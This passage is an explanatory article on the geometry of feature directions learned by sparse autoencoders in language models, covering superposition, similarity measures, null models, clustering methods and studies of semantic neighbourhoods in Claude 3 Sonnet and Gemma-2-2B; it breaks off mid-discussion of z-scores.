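# The Geometry of Learned Feature Directions: Clustering by Meaning and Change During Training

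## Features, directions and sparse autoencoders

Language models turn text into long lists of numbers, and to understand how the models work, researchers have to find out what those numbers represent. A common view is that each recognisable property of a text, such as being about chemistry or being in Arabic script, corresponds to a direction in the space the numbers define. Researchers who study feature geometry examine how these directions lie relative to one another, such as whether chemistry points roughly the same way as biology, and how any such pattern develops during training. The subject is part of mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

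Most of the measurements rely on the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a much larger set. SAEs grew out of decades of work on sparse coding and dictionary learning. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers were applying them to models with billions of parameters by mid-2024.

### Activation vectors and the linear representation hypothesis

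A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers of fixed length) and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and the usual reference is *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A token's activation vector at a given layer is the value of its residual stream at that layer.

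An activation vector specifies a point in a high-dimensional space, just as three numbers specify a point in ordinary space. The space has 128 dimensions in a very small model and thousands in a large one. The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special significance, because one could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and get a model that behaves identically. It therefore makes sense to look for meaning in directions and in the angles between them, which a rotation does not change.

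The linear representation hypothesis says what the directions do. In the form that interpretability researchers mostly work with, it holds that an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ is approximately a weighted sum:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the unit vector for the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is a number giving the strength of that feature on this token, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) also explicitly states a sparsity condition, which is that only a few of a very large number of features have a nonzero strength on any given token. In a sentence about enzymes, for example, the features for Hebrew script and tax law would have a strength of zero. Strength can measure how much of a property is present, but for things that don't come in degrees, such as a named person, *Mechanistic Indicators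 of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests reading it as roughly how strongly the input points to that thing, for the purpose of predicting the next token.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue that networks store features as directions partly because this makes the features easy to extract. Networks consist mostly of linear operations, so a single neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature that lies along a direction by multiplying and adding. Information stored in a more tangled form would take several layers to extract.

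There is good evidence that models represent many individual concepts as directions, but poor evidence that they represent everything this way. The best-known early example is arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one set of word vectors reached 75% accuracy on such analogies in one test but fell below 30% on a larger one. The survey also describes a model trained on the board game Othello, in which a linear readout could tell black discs from white ones only 62 to 75% of the time but could tell "mine" from "yours" with 99% accuracy. The experimenters hadn't tried the second description at first, so they initially missed that the information had a direction.

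Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all features as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some features this way. The strong version has known counterexamples, such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute, because a failure for one concept in one model is little evidence about other concepts or models. Work on feature geometry needs an intermediate version, in which enough concepts have their own directions for the angles between them to be worth measuring.

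### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

The hypothesis doesn't say which directions a model uses, and nobody can read them off the weights. An SAE estimates them from examples. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, gave the version that much later work builds on. For an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ with $n$ numbers and an SAE with $m$ features, where $m$ is usually much larger than $n$, it computes

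$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big) \qquad\text{(encoder)}$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d \qquad\text{(decoder)}$$

The encoder subtracts an offset, multiplies by a matrix $W_e$, adds a bias for each feature and applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The output $\mathbf{f}$ is a list of $m$ feature strengths. The decoder multiplies each strength by the matching column of $W_d$ and adds up the results, which gives a reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ of the original vector. Training adjusts both matrices and both biases to make the following loss small, on average over all the activation vectors in the training set:

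$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2+\lambda\|\mathbf{f}\|_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature strengths times a constant $\lambda$, and it pushes most strengths to zero. The columns of $W_d$ must have length one; otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every column to compensate. A common alternative drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest strengths on each token, setting the rest to zero.

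Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a transformer with a single layer. The vectors came from 512 neurons inside that layer rather than from the residual stream, but the equations are the same for both. One of the features responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the model's training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. When the researchers held the feature at its maximum while the model continued a list of numbers, the output shifted toward Arabic script. This test was useful because an SAE is trained without information about how the model uses its activations, so it could in principle learn patterns in the text that the model doesn't use.

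The Arabic feature differs from the concept "Arabic script". An SAE feature is a learned unit that takes a numerical value on each token. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a quality that an input may or may not have and that people can put into words. We therefore need to check how well a feature matches a concept. Here the match is imperfect, because the Arabic feature misses some instances of the prefix "al-", which a second Arabic feature detects.

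SAEs have also had a mixed record as practical tools. Two large evaluations found that they do no better than simple baselines at detecting a concept chosen in advance or steering a model towards one, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved its effort to other work. Peng and colleagues reply that these tests all start from a known concept, while the strength of SAEs is listing concepts that nobody specified beforehand. This is the relevant use for geometry, because mapping the directions requires a long list of them.

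### A worked example, and why the decoder supplies the direction

Take a model whose activation vectors have only three numbers, and two invented features:

- biology, with direction $\mathbf{d}_B = (0.8,\ 0.6,\ 0)$
- chemistry, with direction $\mathbf{d}_C = (0.8,\ 0,\ 0.6)$

Both vectors have length one. On the token "enzyme", biology is active with strength 2 and chemistry with strength 1, every other feature is at zero, and the offset is zero too. The activation vector is then

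$$\mathbf{x} = 2\,(0.8,\ 0.6,\ 0)+1\,(0.8,\ 0,\ 0.6) = (2.4,\ 1.2,\ 0.6)$$

The usual measure of how nearly two vectors point the same way is their cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the product of the lengths:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular (or "orthogonal") ones and −1 for opposite ones. The biology and chemistry vectors have length one, so the denominator is 1 and their cosine similarity is $0.8\times0.8+0.6\times0+0\times0.6=0.64$, which corresponds to an angle of about 50 degrees.

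That overlap distorts measurements of a feature's strength. Suppose the next layer measures how much biology is present by taking the dot product of $\mathbf{x}$ with $\mathbf{d}_B$. The result is $2.4\times0.8+1.2\times0.6=2.64$, although the true strength is 2. The surplus of 0.64, which researchers call interference, is chemistry's strength of 1 times the cosine similarity of 0.64.

The vector $(0,\ 5/3,\ 0)$ is a better detector. It is perpendicular to the chemistry direction, so chemistry doesn't affect its dot product with $\mathbf{x}$, which is exactly 2. The vector $(0,\ 0,\ 5/3)$ likewise recovers chemistry's strength of 1. The best vector for detecting a feature can therefore differ from the vector the feature adds to the activation. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) makes the same point with the concepts "cat" and "happy". Their representation vectors overlap,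 but the probe vector for each is perpendicular to the representation vector of the other.

An SAE has both kinds of vector for every feature. The feature's row in $W_e$ is used to detect it, and its column in $W_d$ is what the feature adds to the reconstruction. Because $\mathbf{d}_i$ plays that second role in the linear representation hypothesis, researchers take the decoder column, scaled to length one, as the feature's direction. This choice affects any study of clustering. In the example, the decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.64 but the detectors are perpendicular, so anyone who compared the detectors would conclude that biology and chemistry are unrelated.

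Trained SAEs show the same divergence. Neel Nanda, who replicated the work of Bricken and colleagues, found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a feature's encoder and decoder vectors. The original SAEs included three features for base64 (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits). Their decoder vectors were close together, but their encoder vectors were tilted away from one another, which helps the SAE distinguish the three features.

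### Superposition and what the toy models predicted

Language models seem to have far more features than dimensions. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. No set of linear detectors can then cancel every overlap at once.

A space of $n$ dimensions can hold at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. A model can therefore represent more features than it has dimensions while keeping the interference between them small. Sparsity reduces interference further, because a feature interferes with others only when it is active, and sparse features are rarely active.

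Elhage and colleagues studied the trade-off in networks small enough to inspect completely. Each input $\mathbf{x}$ was an artificial list of features, where every feature was zero with probability $S$ and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compressed the list into fewer dimensions with a matrix $W$ and reconstructed it approximately as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}W\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b})$. Column $W_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, so the experimenters could read each learned direction directly from the matrix.

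With five features of varying importance and two dimensions, the network kept more features as sparsity increased. When all features were active most of the time, it kept only the two most important ones, at right angles. At 80% sparsity it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, in a pentagon.

The loss explains the pattern. When features are very sparse, the inputs that matter most are those with a single active feature. For such inputs, with the active feature at 1 and all features equally important, the loss is

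$$\sum_i\big(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\|W_i\|^2+b_i)\big)^2+\sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i+b_j)^2$$

The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second measures interference and grows with the overlap between each pair of directions. Negative overlaps add nothing to it here, because ReLU sets them to zero, and a slightly negative bias $b_j$ can also cancel small positive ones. In a regular pentagon, neighbours have a cosine similarity of about 0.31 and the remaining pairs about −0.81, so the bias only needs to cancel the overlaps of 0.31.

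The remaining problem resembles the Thomson problem in physics, which is to find how electrons that repel one another will settle on the surface of a sphere. In larger runs, with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the directions formed opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons, with separate groups at right angles to one another. Elhage and colleagues suspected that such neat shapes were partly specific to their toy model.

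Directions for features that are sparse, equally important and statistically independent are predicted to spread out. Positive overlaps stay small, and the network filters them out as noise. The loss doesn't depend on what the features mean, so which features end up as neighbours should be arbitrary. The direction nearest to chemistry could as easily be tax law as biology. Independence is a strong assumption for language, though, since topics like chemistry and biology often appear in the same paragraph. In small experiments in the same paper with features that always occur together, the networks put their directions at right angles where there was room and side by side where there wasn't.

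A year later, in the first detailed SAE results from a language model, Bricken and colleagues found that features came in groups of close relatives, with several for base64 and several for Arabic script. As they enlarged the SAE from 512 features to 4,096 and then 16,384, the number of base64 features went from one to three to many more. Related features also had small angles between their decoder vectors. Bricken and colleagues called the older idea of evenly spaced, mutually repelling features the "isotropic superposition model" and concluded that it was missing something crucial. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, likewise count semantic clusters among the structures that the standard account of superposition leaves unexplained. On that account, two features that respond to nearly the same text and point in nearly the same direction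 interfere with each other the most, so training should have driven them apart.

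## What it means for two features to be close, and how to measure it

Bricken and colleagues reported that related features had small angles between their decoder vectors. Checking this across thousands of features requires a definition of "related" that doesn't depend on the angle, and a way to tell whether an angle is smaller than would be expected by chance.

### Direction, use and meaning

Two features can be close in direction, in use or in meaning. They are close in direction if their decoder vectors have a high cosine similarity, and close in use if they are often active in the same stretches of text, which researchers call co-occurrence. They are close in meaning if people or a language model would give them similar labels. Computing cosine similarity requires only the SAE's weights. Measuring co-occurrence requires running the model on a large sample of text, and comparing meanings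 requires a label for every feature.

Any two of these measures can disagree. Cosine similarity doesn't measure whether two features are active on the same tokens, as *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that cosine similarity and co-activation don't constrain each other, even in an SAE that reconstructs every activation perfectly. Suppose all activations lie along a single direction and differ only in strength. One feature could be active for strengths up to 2 and another for strengths above 2. Their cosine similarity is 1, but they are never active on the same token. Now suppose every activation is the sum of two perpendicular vectors of equal length, with one feature for each vector. The features' cosine similarity is 0, but they are always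 active together. Both examples are artificial, and the second is unlikely to arise in training because a single feature pointing along the sum would reconstruct the activations equally well with a lower sparsity penalty.

Features in a trained SAE can be close in meaning but not in direction, as some spelling features show. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) describes a search for the best feature for each of 23 word openings, all starting with "a" and one or two letters long. In an SAE with 131,072 features, the median cosine similarity among the 22 distinct directions was 0.008, which is close to zero. In an SAE with 32,768 features it was 0.144, so the similarity can depend on the SAE.

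Ordinary knowledge of texts is enough to show that features can be close in meaning without being used together, and the reverse. Features for the spellings "colour" and "color" would have almost the same meaning but would seldom be active in the same document. A feature for semicolons would often be active in the same code as one for sorting algorithms, though their meanings are different.

On average, though, features with more similar directions also have more similar meanings. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, had a language model write an explanation of each feature from the passages that activated it most, then turned the explanations into vectors with a separate text-embedding model. For each pair of features, they compared the similarity of the explanation vectors with the similarity of the decoder vectors. Over 95,206 pairs from 136 SAEs, the rank correlation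 between the two similarities was 0.42, and it was positive in 130 of the SAEs. Squaring the correlation gives 0.18, so the ranking by direction accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the ranking by meaning.

Some of the looseness may come from the labels. A language model that describes many features as "technical terms" makes unrelated features look alike. *SAEExplainer* (2026) proposes a check for this. It takes the 10% of feature pairs that are furthest apart in direction and measures what share of them are also among the 10% with the most similar explanations. If explanations were unrelated to direction, that share would be 10%. However, the check treats every pair it counts as a labelling error, and the spelling features suggest that some of these pairs are labelled correctly. A study of clustering can't assume that features with the same meaning must lie close together.

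### How close random directions come

The simplest null model is a set of unit vectors drawn at random, with every direction equally likely. Take two of them and rotate the space so that one lies along the first axis. Their cosine similarity is then just the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages $1/d$. The cosine similarity therefore has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of

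$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Google's Gemma-2-2B, a model that many of these studies use, has a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions. The cosine similarity between two random directions in that space has a standard deviation of about 0.021, so almost every random pair is close to perpendicular. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) shows that the angles between random directions are nearly normally distributed around 90 degrees from about five dimensions upwards.

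Researchers usually look at a feature's nearest neighbour, however, which is the most extreme of thousands of draws. Among 16,384 random vectors, the largest cosine similarity with a given direction is typically about four standard deviations above zero, or 0.08. The closest of all 134 million pairs has a similarity of about 0.12, according to the extreme-value law that Cai and colleagues derive. In GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.036, so the nearest of 16,384 random neighbours has a similarity of about 0.14.

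So whether a cosine similarity of 0.15, an angle of 81 degrees, is large depends on the model and on how the pair was chosen. It is seven standard deviations from zero for two Gemma features chosen in advance, but about what chance would produce for the nearest neighbour of a GPT-2 Small feature.

Rejecting this null model shows only that the directions are not scattered evenly over the sphere, and they could be uneven for reasons unrelated to meaning. A stricter null model keeps the real directions and shuffles their labels, so that the data and the comparison are equally uneven.

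### Shared directions and frequent features

One common source of unevenness is a direction that all the vectors share. Suppose every feature direction has a component of 0.6 along the same unit vector $\mathbf{m}$, and the remainders are perpendicular to $\mathbf{m}$ and to each other:

$$\mathbf{d}_i = 0.6\,\mathbf{m}+0.8\,\mathbf{e}_i, \qquad \mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j = 0.36+0.64\,(\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{e}_j) = 0.36$$

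Every pair then has a cosine similarity of 0.36, far above what the random model predicts, although the features have nothing in common beyond $\mathbf{m}$. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) found an effect of this size in the small model Pythia-160m. The study grouped the model's activation vectors with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until the centres stop moving. The centres had a mean pairwise cosine similarity of 0.362, and subtracting the mean activation reduced it to 0.002. The effect may be smaller for SAE decoder vectors, because the SAE's constant offset can absorb the mean.

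The correction is to subtract the average of all the decoder vectors from each one, rescale to length one and recompute the cosines. Centring also pushes the average cosine similarity to about zero however the points are arranged, as *IsoScore* (2021) shows for word vectors. This happens because centred vectors add up to zero before rescaling, so positive and negative products have to balance. An overall average near zero therefore doesn't count against clusters, and a test for them has to compare some groups of pairs with others.

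Centring also leaves the variance uneven. If the vectors vary much more along a few directions than along the rest, those few dominate every cosine. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) examines a test that compares mean cosines between groups of words, such as names and occupations. It argues that uneven variance can either inflate or compress the differences between groups, and proposes whitening, a transformation that equalises the variance in all directions. Whitening is risky for feature geometry because if biology features cluster because they share a direction, that direction is one source of the uneven variance, and whitening will shrink it. Results are safest when they hold both with and without whitening.

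Frequency similarly distorts measurements of use, because a feature that is active almost everywhere co-occurs with nearly every other feature. Such features also account for a good deal of the activation. In the SAEs that Zhang and Wang examined, the ten most frequently active features supplied a median of 7.8% of the total on each input, and over 30% in some SAEs. A measure of co-occurrence should discount the amount expected from frequency alone.

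### The phi coefficient and Jaccard similarity

To measure co-occurrence, researchers divide a large sample of text into blocks and record which features are active in each. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) used blocks of 256 tokens. Block length matters because the features for "Monday" and "Tuesday" are rarely active on the same token but are often active in the same paragraph.

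For features A and B, let $m_{11}$ be the number of blocks where both are active, $m_{10}$ the number with only A, $m_{01}$ the number with only B and $m_{00}$ the number with neither. Jaccard similarity is the share of blocks with at least one of the features that have both:

$$J = \frac{m_{11}}{m_{11}+m_{10}+m_{01}}$$

The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

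$$\phi = \frac{m_{11}m_{00}-m_{10}m_{01}}{\sqrt{(m_{11}+m_{10})(m_{01}+m_{00})(m_{11}+m_{01})(m_{10}+m_{00})}}$$

Suppose that out of 10,000 blocks, A is active in 200, B in 300 and both in 120:

| | B active | B inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A active | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| A inactive | 180 | 9,620 | 9,800 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

$$J = \frac{120}{380} \approx 0.32, \qquad \phi = \frac{120\times 9{,}620-80\times 180}{\sqrt{200\times 9{,}800\times 300\times 9{,}700}} \approx 0.48$$

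If the features were independent, they would coincide in about 6 blocks (2% of 300), so 120 is twenty times the chance level.

Jaccard similarity and phi differ for frequent features. Two unrelated features that are each active in 9,000 of the 10,000 blocks will both be active in about 8,100 by chance. At that overlap, their Jaccard similarity is 0.82, which looks like a strong relationship, while phi is exactly zero. Phi is the cosine similarity between the features' lists of 10,000 zeros and ones after subtracting each list's mean, which removes the overlap expected by chance. Without the subtraction, the pair would score 0.9. The co-activation measure that Suvorikova and colleagues use doesn't subtract the means, so it can also overstate the relationship between features that are nearly always active.

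Phi has its own weakness, because it can be low even when a narrow feature is active only where a broad one is. If an enzyme feature is active in 20 blocks, and a general biology feature is active in those 20 and 1,980 others, phi is only 0.09. The overlap coefficient, which divides the number of shared blocks by the number where the rarer feature is active, is 1. Li and colleagues compared five such measures and found that groups built from phi matched the directions best.

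### Clustering algorithms and agreement scores

Clustering algorithms turn a table of similarities into groups. The crudest method is to link every pair whose similarity reaches a threshold and call each connected set a cluster. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this for an SAE trained on Mistral-7B, with a threshold of 0.5. This method can put unrelated features in the same cluster. If A is 60 degrees from B and B is 60 degrees from C, both pairs have a cosine similarity of 0.5 and are linked, but A and C can be 120 degrees apart.

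Spectral clustering is less sensitive to a single stray link. It treats the similarities $A_{ij}$ as strengths of connection in a network and computes the matrix

$$L = I-D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix holding each feature's total connection strength. If the network consisted of $k$ groups with no links between them, the $k$ eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues would be enough to identify the groups exactly. In a real network the groups are linked, and the eigenvectors identify them approximately. The algorithm therefore describes each feature by its $k$ entries in those eigenvectors and runs k-means on the result. The user has to choose $k$, and every feature goes into some group. Asked for three clusters, the algorithm returns three, even from random directions.

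Li and colleagues got round this by clustering the same features twice, once by co-occurrence and once by cosine similarity, and measuring how far the two groupings agreed. If $P(u,v)$ is the share of features in group $u$ of one clustering and group $v$ of the other, their mutual information is

$$I(U,V)=\sum_{u,v}P(u,v)\log\frac{P(u,v)}{P(u)\,P(v)}$$

Mutual information measures how much knowing a feature's group in one clustering tells you about its group in the other. Even unrelated clusterings score above zero by chance, and they score higher when there are many small groups. Adjusted mutual information subtracts the value expected by chance and rescales the result, so that 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical groupings.

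As a null model, Li and colleagues shuffled the labels of the cosine-based groups. They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's co-occurrence group from its direction, tested it on a held-out fifth of the features, and compared its accuracy with that for random directions. In a simpler check that needs no clusters, they computed phi between each feature and its nearest neighbours in direction, and found that it was higher than for randomly chosen partners. The difference was smaller in the model's first layer than in the middle.

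These methods assign every feature to a cluster, whereas HDBSCAN can leave features out. It looks for dense regions by first finding the distance from each point to its $m$-th nearest neighbour. It then treats any two points as at least as far apart as the larger of their two neighbour distances, which pushes isolated points further from everything else. HDBSCAN then links points within a distance threshold, gradually raises the threshold, and keeps the groups that persist over a wide range of values. Points outside those groups count as noise. The user sets a minimum cluster size but not the number of clusters.

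In *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters of the SAE Decoder*, Team Steer applied HDBSCAN to SAE decoder vectors from every layer of GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, using cosine distance. Most features didn't cluster. In Gemma, the algorithm labeled more than 90% of them as noise in every layer. In GPT-2 Small, it clustered at most about 35%, and only one layer reached that share.

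Some clusters were easy to interpret. One consisted of 17 features for compass directions, and another contained features for days of the week plus one for "yesterday". Features can also point in similar directions for reasons other than subject matter. Five features in one cluster all responded to the word "side", in senses that included the sides of an argument. A cluster of eleven features seemed to be about cooking, with labels about olive oil and baking times, but a language model had labelled two of its members as punctuation and one as numerical values. Team Steer took this as a sign that the individual labels were poor and that the cluster revealed the real topic. But the labels may have been right, and those features may detect punctuation and quantities in recipes.

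The team chose these examples by hand and reported no comparison with random directions, so the study shows that interpretable clusters exist but not how common they are. The noise figures don't rule out a wider tendency for related features to be close, because HDBSCAN looks for tight groups surrounded by sparser space. If all biology features pointed in slightly similar directions, with cosines of about 0.1, the pattern could be statistically unmistakable and HDBSCAN could still classify every one of them as noise.

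### Why a picture cannot establish a cluster

Much of the early evidence for groups of related features came from two-dimensional maps made with t-SNE or UMAP, algorithms that try to keep neighbours in the original space close together on the map. Features on these maps often form clusters with a recognisable theme.

t-SNE begins by turning distances into neighbour probabilities. The probability that point $i$ picks $j$ as its neighbour is

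$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-\|\mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{x}_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(-\|\mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{x}_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

with $\sigma_i$ set so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. The algorithm then arranges the points on the page to reproduce these probabilities. If a constant is added to every squared distance, the same factor appears above and below the line and cancels. Two data sets, one with widely separated groups and one with groups that barely differ, can therefore produce exactly the same map. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, use this to prove that any clustered t-SNE map could have come from data with arbitrarily weak clusters.

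They also show that t-SNE is unstable when points are almost equidistant. Starting from 200 equidistant points, they changed the squared distances by about 1% and obtained completely different maps. UMAP was similarly unstable in a smaller set of experiments. Feature directions are also nearly equidistant. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so for random directions in 2,304 dimensions it is 2 with a standard deviation of only 0.04, or 2%.

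Biologists use the same maps to display cell types, and have argued over them for years. *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) argues that reducing hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two distorts the data so badly that the maps are counterproductive even for exploration. *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* (Lause, Berens and Kobak, 2024) replies that the maps distort distances but preserve neighbourhoods. In its tests on three data sets, a cell's neighbours on the map identified its type with over 90% accuracy, although fewer than 40% of them were its nearest neighbours in the original space. It also found that groups looked much better separated on the map than they were in the original data. This makes the map easier to read for someone who already knows the cell types exist, but can mislead someone asking whether clusters exist at all. The paper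 recommends using the maps to form hypotheses and testing these in the full space.

### A test for named subjects

We can test the claim that biology features lie nearer to chemistry features than to law features in the full space, without clustering or maps. The design below adapts the word-group tests described earlier, and all its numbers are invented.

First, a language model labels the features from the text that activates them, without access to their directions or to any clusters. If it saw the clusters, the labels would partly reflect the geometry under test. Say this yields 60 biology features, 50 chemistry features and 40 law features. After centring the decoder vectors, the researcher averages the cosine similarity over each kind of pair:

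| Pairs | Number of pairs | Mean cosine similarity (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Within biology | 1,770 | 0.09 |
| Biology and chemistry | 3,000 | 0.05 |
| Biology and law | 2,400 | 0.01 |

Chemistry is closer to biology than law is, by 0.04. This difference is less certain than it would be if the thousands of pairs were independent. Each feature appears in dozens of pairs, so one odd chemistry feature would shift 60 of them at once. The researcher should therefore shuffle labels across features, not across pairs. To compare chemistry with law, the researcher keeps the biology group fixed, randomly relabels the other 90 features, 50 as "chemistry" and 40 as "law", and recomputes the difference. Suppose that 10,000 shuffles give differences centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.008, and that none reaches 0.04. The one-sided p-value is then 1 in 10,001. A separate shuffle of the biology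 and law labels tests whether biology features are closer to one another than to law features.

A low p-value would still have several possible explanations. A few near-duplicate features can raise the average. Ten biology features with mutual cosines of 0.8 account for only 45 of the 1,770 pairs but contribute 0.02 to the mean of 0.09. To detect this, the report of results should include the median, and the test should be repeated without pairs above 0.7, the level at which Zhang and Wang count two features as redundant. If law features are rarer than chemistry features, frequency could also affect the result, so the labels should be shuffled only among features of similar frequency. Shared vocabulary is harder to control for, since "cell" and "bond" have uses outside science and a shared word can make features close even when its senses differ, as the "side" cluster showed.

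Biology features would co-occur more with chemistry features than with law features, because biology and chemistry share textbooks. To separate this effect from that of meaning, the researcher can compare biology–chemistry pairs with biology–law pairs that have the same phi, which measures co-occurrence. If the gap of 0.04 disappears, the features' directions reflect which texts they appear in, with no further effect of meaning.

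## Whether features of the same subject lie in the same region

The question about biology and chemistry features is part of a broader one, whether features for the same subject share a region of activation space. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic published the first evidence in 2023 and 2024, in maps of feature directions. Later studies measured much larger regions in Gemma-2-2B.

### Neighbourhoods in Anthropic's models

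Bricken and colleagues plotted the feature directions of their three SAEs in a single UMAP. The two clusters they named, base64 and Arabic script, correspond to kinds of text rather than subjects.

Bricken and colleagues' SAEs did contain subject features. One for abstract algebra and topology makes the model more likely to produce "quotient" or "subgroup" next, and one for gravitation and field theory does the same for "gauge" and "Lagrangian". The researchers drew a diagram linking these to broader features in the smaller SAEs wherever the cosine similarity between two features' activations on the same tokens was above about 0.4. The diagram shows which mathematics and physics features tend to be active together, but not which ones point in similar directions.

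Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) compared feature directions in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic released in March 2024. They picked a feature and searched all three SAEs for the features whose decoder vectors had the highest cosine similarity with it.

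Features for other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio, were close to a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Features for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and Solano County were further away, and features for tourist attractions in other countries, such as the Isle of Skye in Scotland, were further still.

The biological example starts from a feature for immunology. One group of nearby features concerns weakened immune systems. On the drawing, this group gradually gives way to features for specific illnesses such as colds and flu, then immune responses, then organ systems. Another side has features for microscopic parts of the immune system, such as immunoglobulins, followed by features for techniques such as vaccination. A separate group at the edge concerns immunity in its legal and social senses. The neighbourhood therefore isn't purely biological, since legal immunity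 shares a word with immunology but not a subject.

The third example, around a feature for inner conflict, had no clearly separate groups. Features for balancing trade-offs were near those for opposing principles and legal conflict, and all of these were some distance from features for reluctance and guilt.

These neighbours are very unlikely to be due to chance, so they are strong evidence against the older prediction that a feature's neighbours are arbitrary. About 12 million features in the largest SAE were active at least once in a test sample. Even if 1,000 of them were about San Francisco, a neighbour picked at random would be about San Francisco less than once in 10,000 tries.

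However, these examples don't show how common the pattern is. Templeton and colleagues chose the starting features and judged by eye whether the neighbours were related. Combining three SAEs also adds near-copies. For example, the single San Francisco feature in the smallest SAE corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. And a search that starts from one immunology feature misses any that lie elsewhere, so it can't show whether the subject occupies one region or several.

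### Three coarse regions in Gemma-2-2B

Hussein, Raval and colleagues (*Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025) used UMAP to map 16,384 features from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma models. They had a language model name the clusters and found that many features concern programming. They don't specify whether UMAP placed the features by direction or by some other property, so the map is weak evidence about geometry.

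Li and colleagues tested for large regions more directly, using an SAE with about 16,000 features at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, near the middle of the model. They ran the model on 50,000 documents from the Pile, a large public collection of text from many sources. They took up to four blocks of 256 tokens from each document and counted a feature as active if its strength was above 1. They then grouped the features by co-occurrence, without using their directions.

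When Li and colleagues asked the algorithm for two groups, one contained features mostly active in code and mathematics, and the other contained features for ordinary English text. When they asked for three, the English group split into one part most active in dialogue and short texts, such as chat logs and parliamentary proceedings, and another most active in scientific papers. They described the groups in a separate step: they ran 10,000 documents through the model, recorded which group had the largest share of its features active in each block, and compared the result with the Pile's record of where each document came from. The code and mathematics group appeared with all five co-occurrence measures they tried, so it doesn't depend on the choice of phi.

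They then checked whether features in the same group point in similar directions, using the two comparisons described earlier. The agreement between co-occurrence groups and direction groups was 954 standard deviations above the average for shuffled labels. A classifier that predicted a feature's co-occurrence group from its direction beat the same classifier with random directions by 74 standard deviations.

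These numbers rule out the possibility that direction and co-occurrence are unrelated, but they don't measure how closely related they are. Each one is a ratio:

$$z=\frac{\text{observed score}-\text{mean score under the null model}}{\text{standard deviation under the null model}}$$

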